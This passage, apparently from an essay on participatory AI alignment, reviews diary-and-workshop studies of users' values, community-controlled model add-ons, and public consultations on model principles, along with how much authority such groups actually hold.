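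This would help a developer interpret choices, and it might help annotators put into words values they normally take for granted. But Arzberger and colleagues didn't build or test it. They define a situation as a nearly infinite number of factors, so a developer would have to guess which to record, and an outsider might never think to ask who belongs to which lineage. Knowing more about an annotator also makes her choices better evidence, but it doesn't give her any more standing to choose for others.

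Arzberger has since tried part of the idea with a different team. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 people through academic networks, all of whom used language models in research, and held four workshops with them. For two weeks beforehand, the participants kept diaries of answers that seemed wrong or inappropriate. In the workshops, they discussed which of their values each answer had put at risk. One participant had asked about movements against slavery and received mostly American examples. Another had asked for help designing a study and was told that it would be out of touch with lived experience unless it involved people in mental health crises.

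The participants named values, such as intellectual humility and human care, without a list to choose from. This is modest evidence that a diary and a discussion can bring out values that a choice between two answers would hide. Some participants also considered not using the model a legitimate response, but they were deciding for themselves, not for a community. The participants then sketched tools they would like, including a world map showing which places an answer drew on. Nobody built these tools, and several sketches didn't explain how they would work. Academics are used to explaining their principles, so the method might work less well with people who aren't.

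The decentralised alignment that Peter and Devlin propose is also untested, and they develop it through two fictional cases. In one, public institutions run a chatbot that informs voters. Parties and citizens help to design it, and it presents a range of reasonable views. In the other, communities train small language-model add-ons that control how game characters from those communities speak. They license the add-ons to game studios and can withdraw them if they dislike a story. The add-ons use an existing technique, low-rank adaptation, which stores a compact set of changes to a model instead of a new model.

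A general chatbot that gives advice about school fees fits neither case well. Presenting a range of views would respect the user's freedom to disagree with her aunt, but no public body oversees which views are included. An add-on from her community would explain the duty better, but the chatbot would have to identify her community, and its advice might be based on a majority view that she doesn't accept. The power to withdraw the add-on is the most useful part of the proposal, because it would give a community some control after the developer finished training. Peter and Devlin say that researchers still need to test how much of this control communities can exert in practice, and that many communities lack the money and expertise to train anything.

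There is more evidence about consultation, and it isn't encouraging. Peter and Devlin review a project in which Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, yet Anthropic adopted only one of them in its later models. A smaller project, STELA, paid 44 people well and gave them time for group discussion, but the researchers then merged what they said into a single set of rules. Both projects showed that members of the public can produce usable principles, but neither gave them the final decision. Coyne thinks an approach like Anthropic's probably mixes evidence with authority, because an outside group, chosen for instance to be representative, picks the principles. But he also thinks a group probably has authority over designers only if they agree to it, and Anthropic remained free to leave out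 most of the public's principles.

Speakers can also do the research themselves. Zaghouani points to Masakhane, a community effort to build language technology for African languages, in which native speakers work as researchers as well as data providers. It shows that speakers can organize such work, but building language technology is different from collecting preferences about moral questions. Speakers who ran a preference project this way could write the prompts, decide what counts as a misreading, and keep out any concept their community didn't want to share. But they would be a small and unusually educated group of volunteers. To act for the community and not just study it, they would need its agreement, and the developer would have to promise to abide by their decisions.
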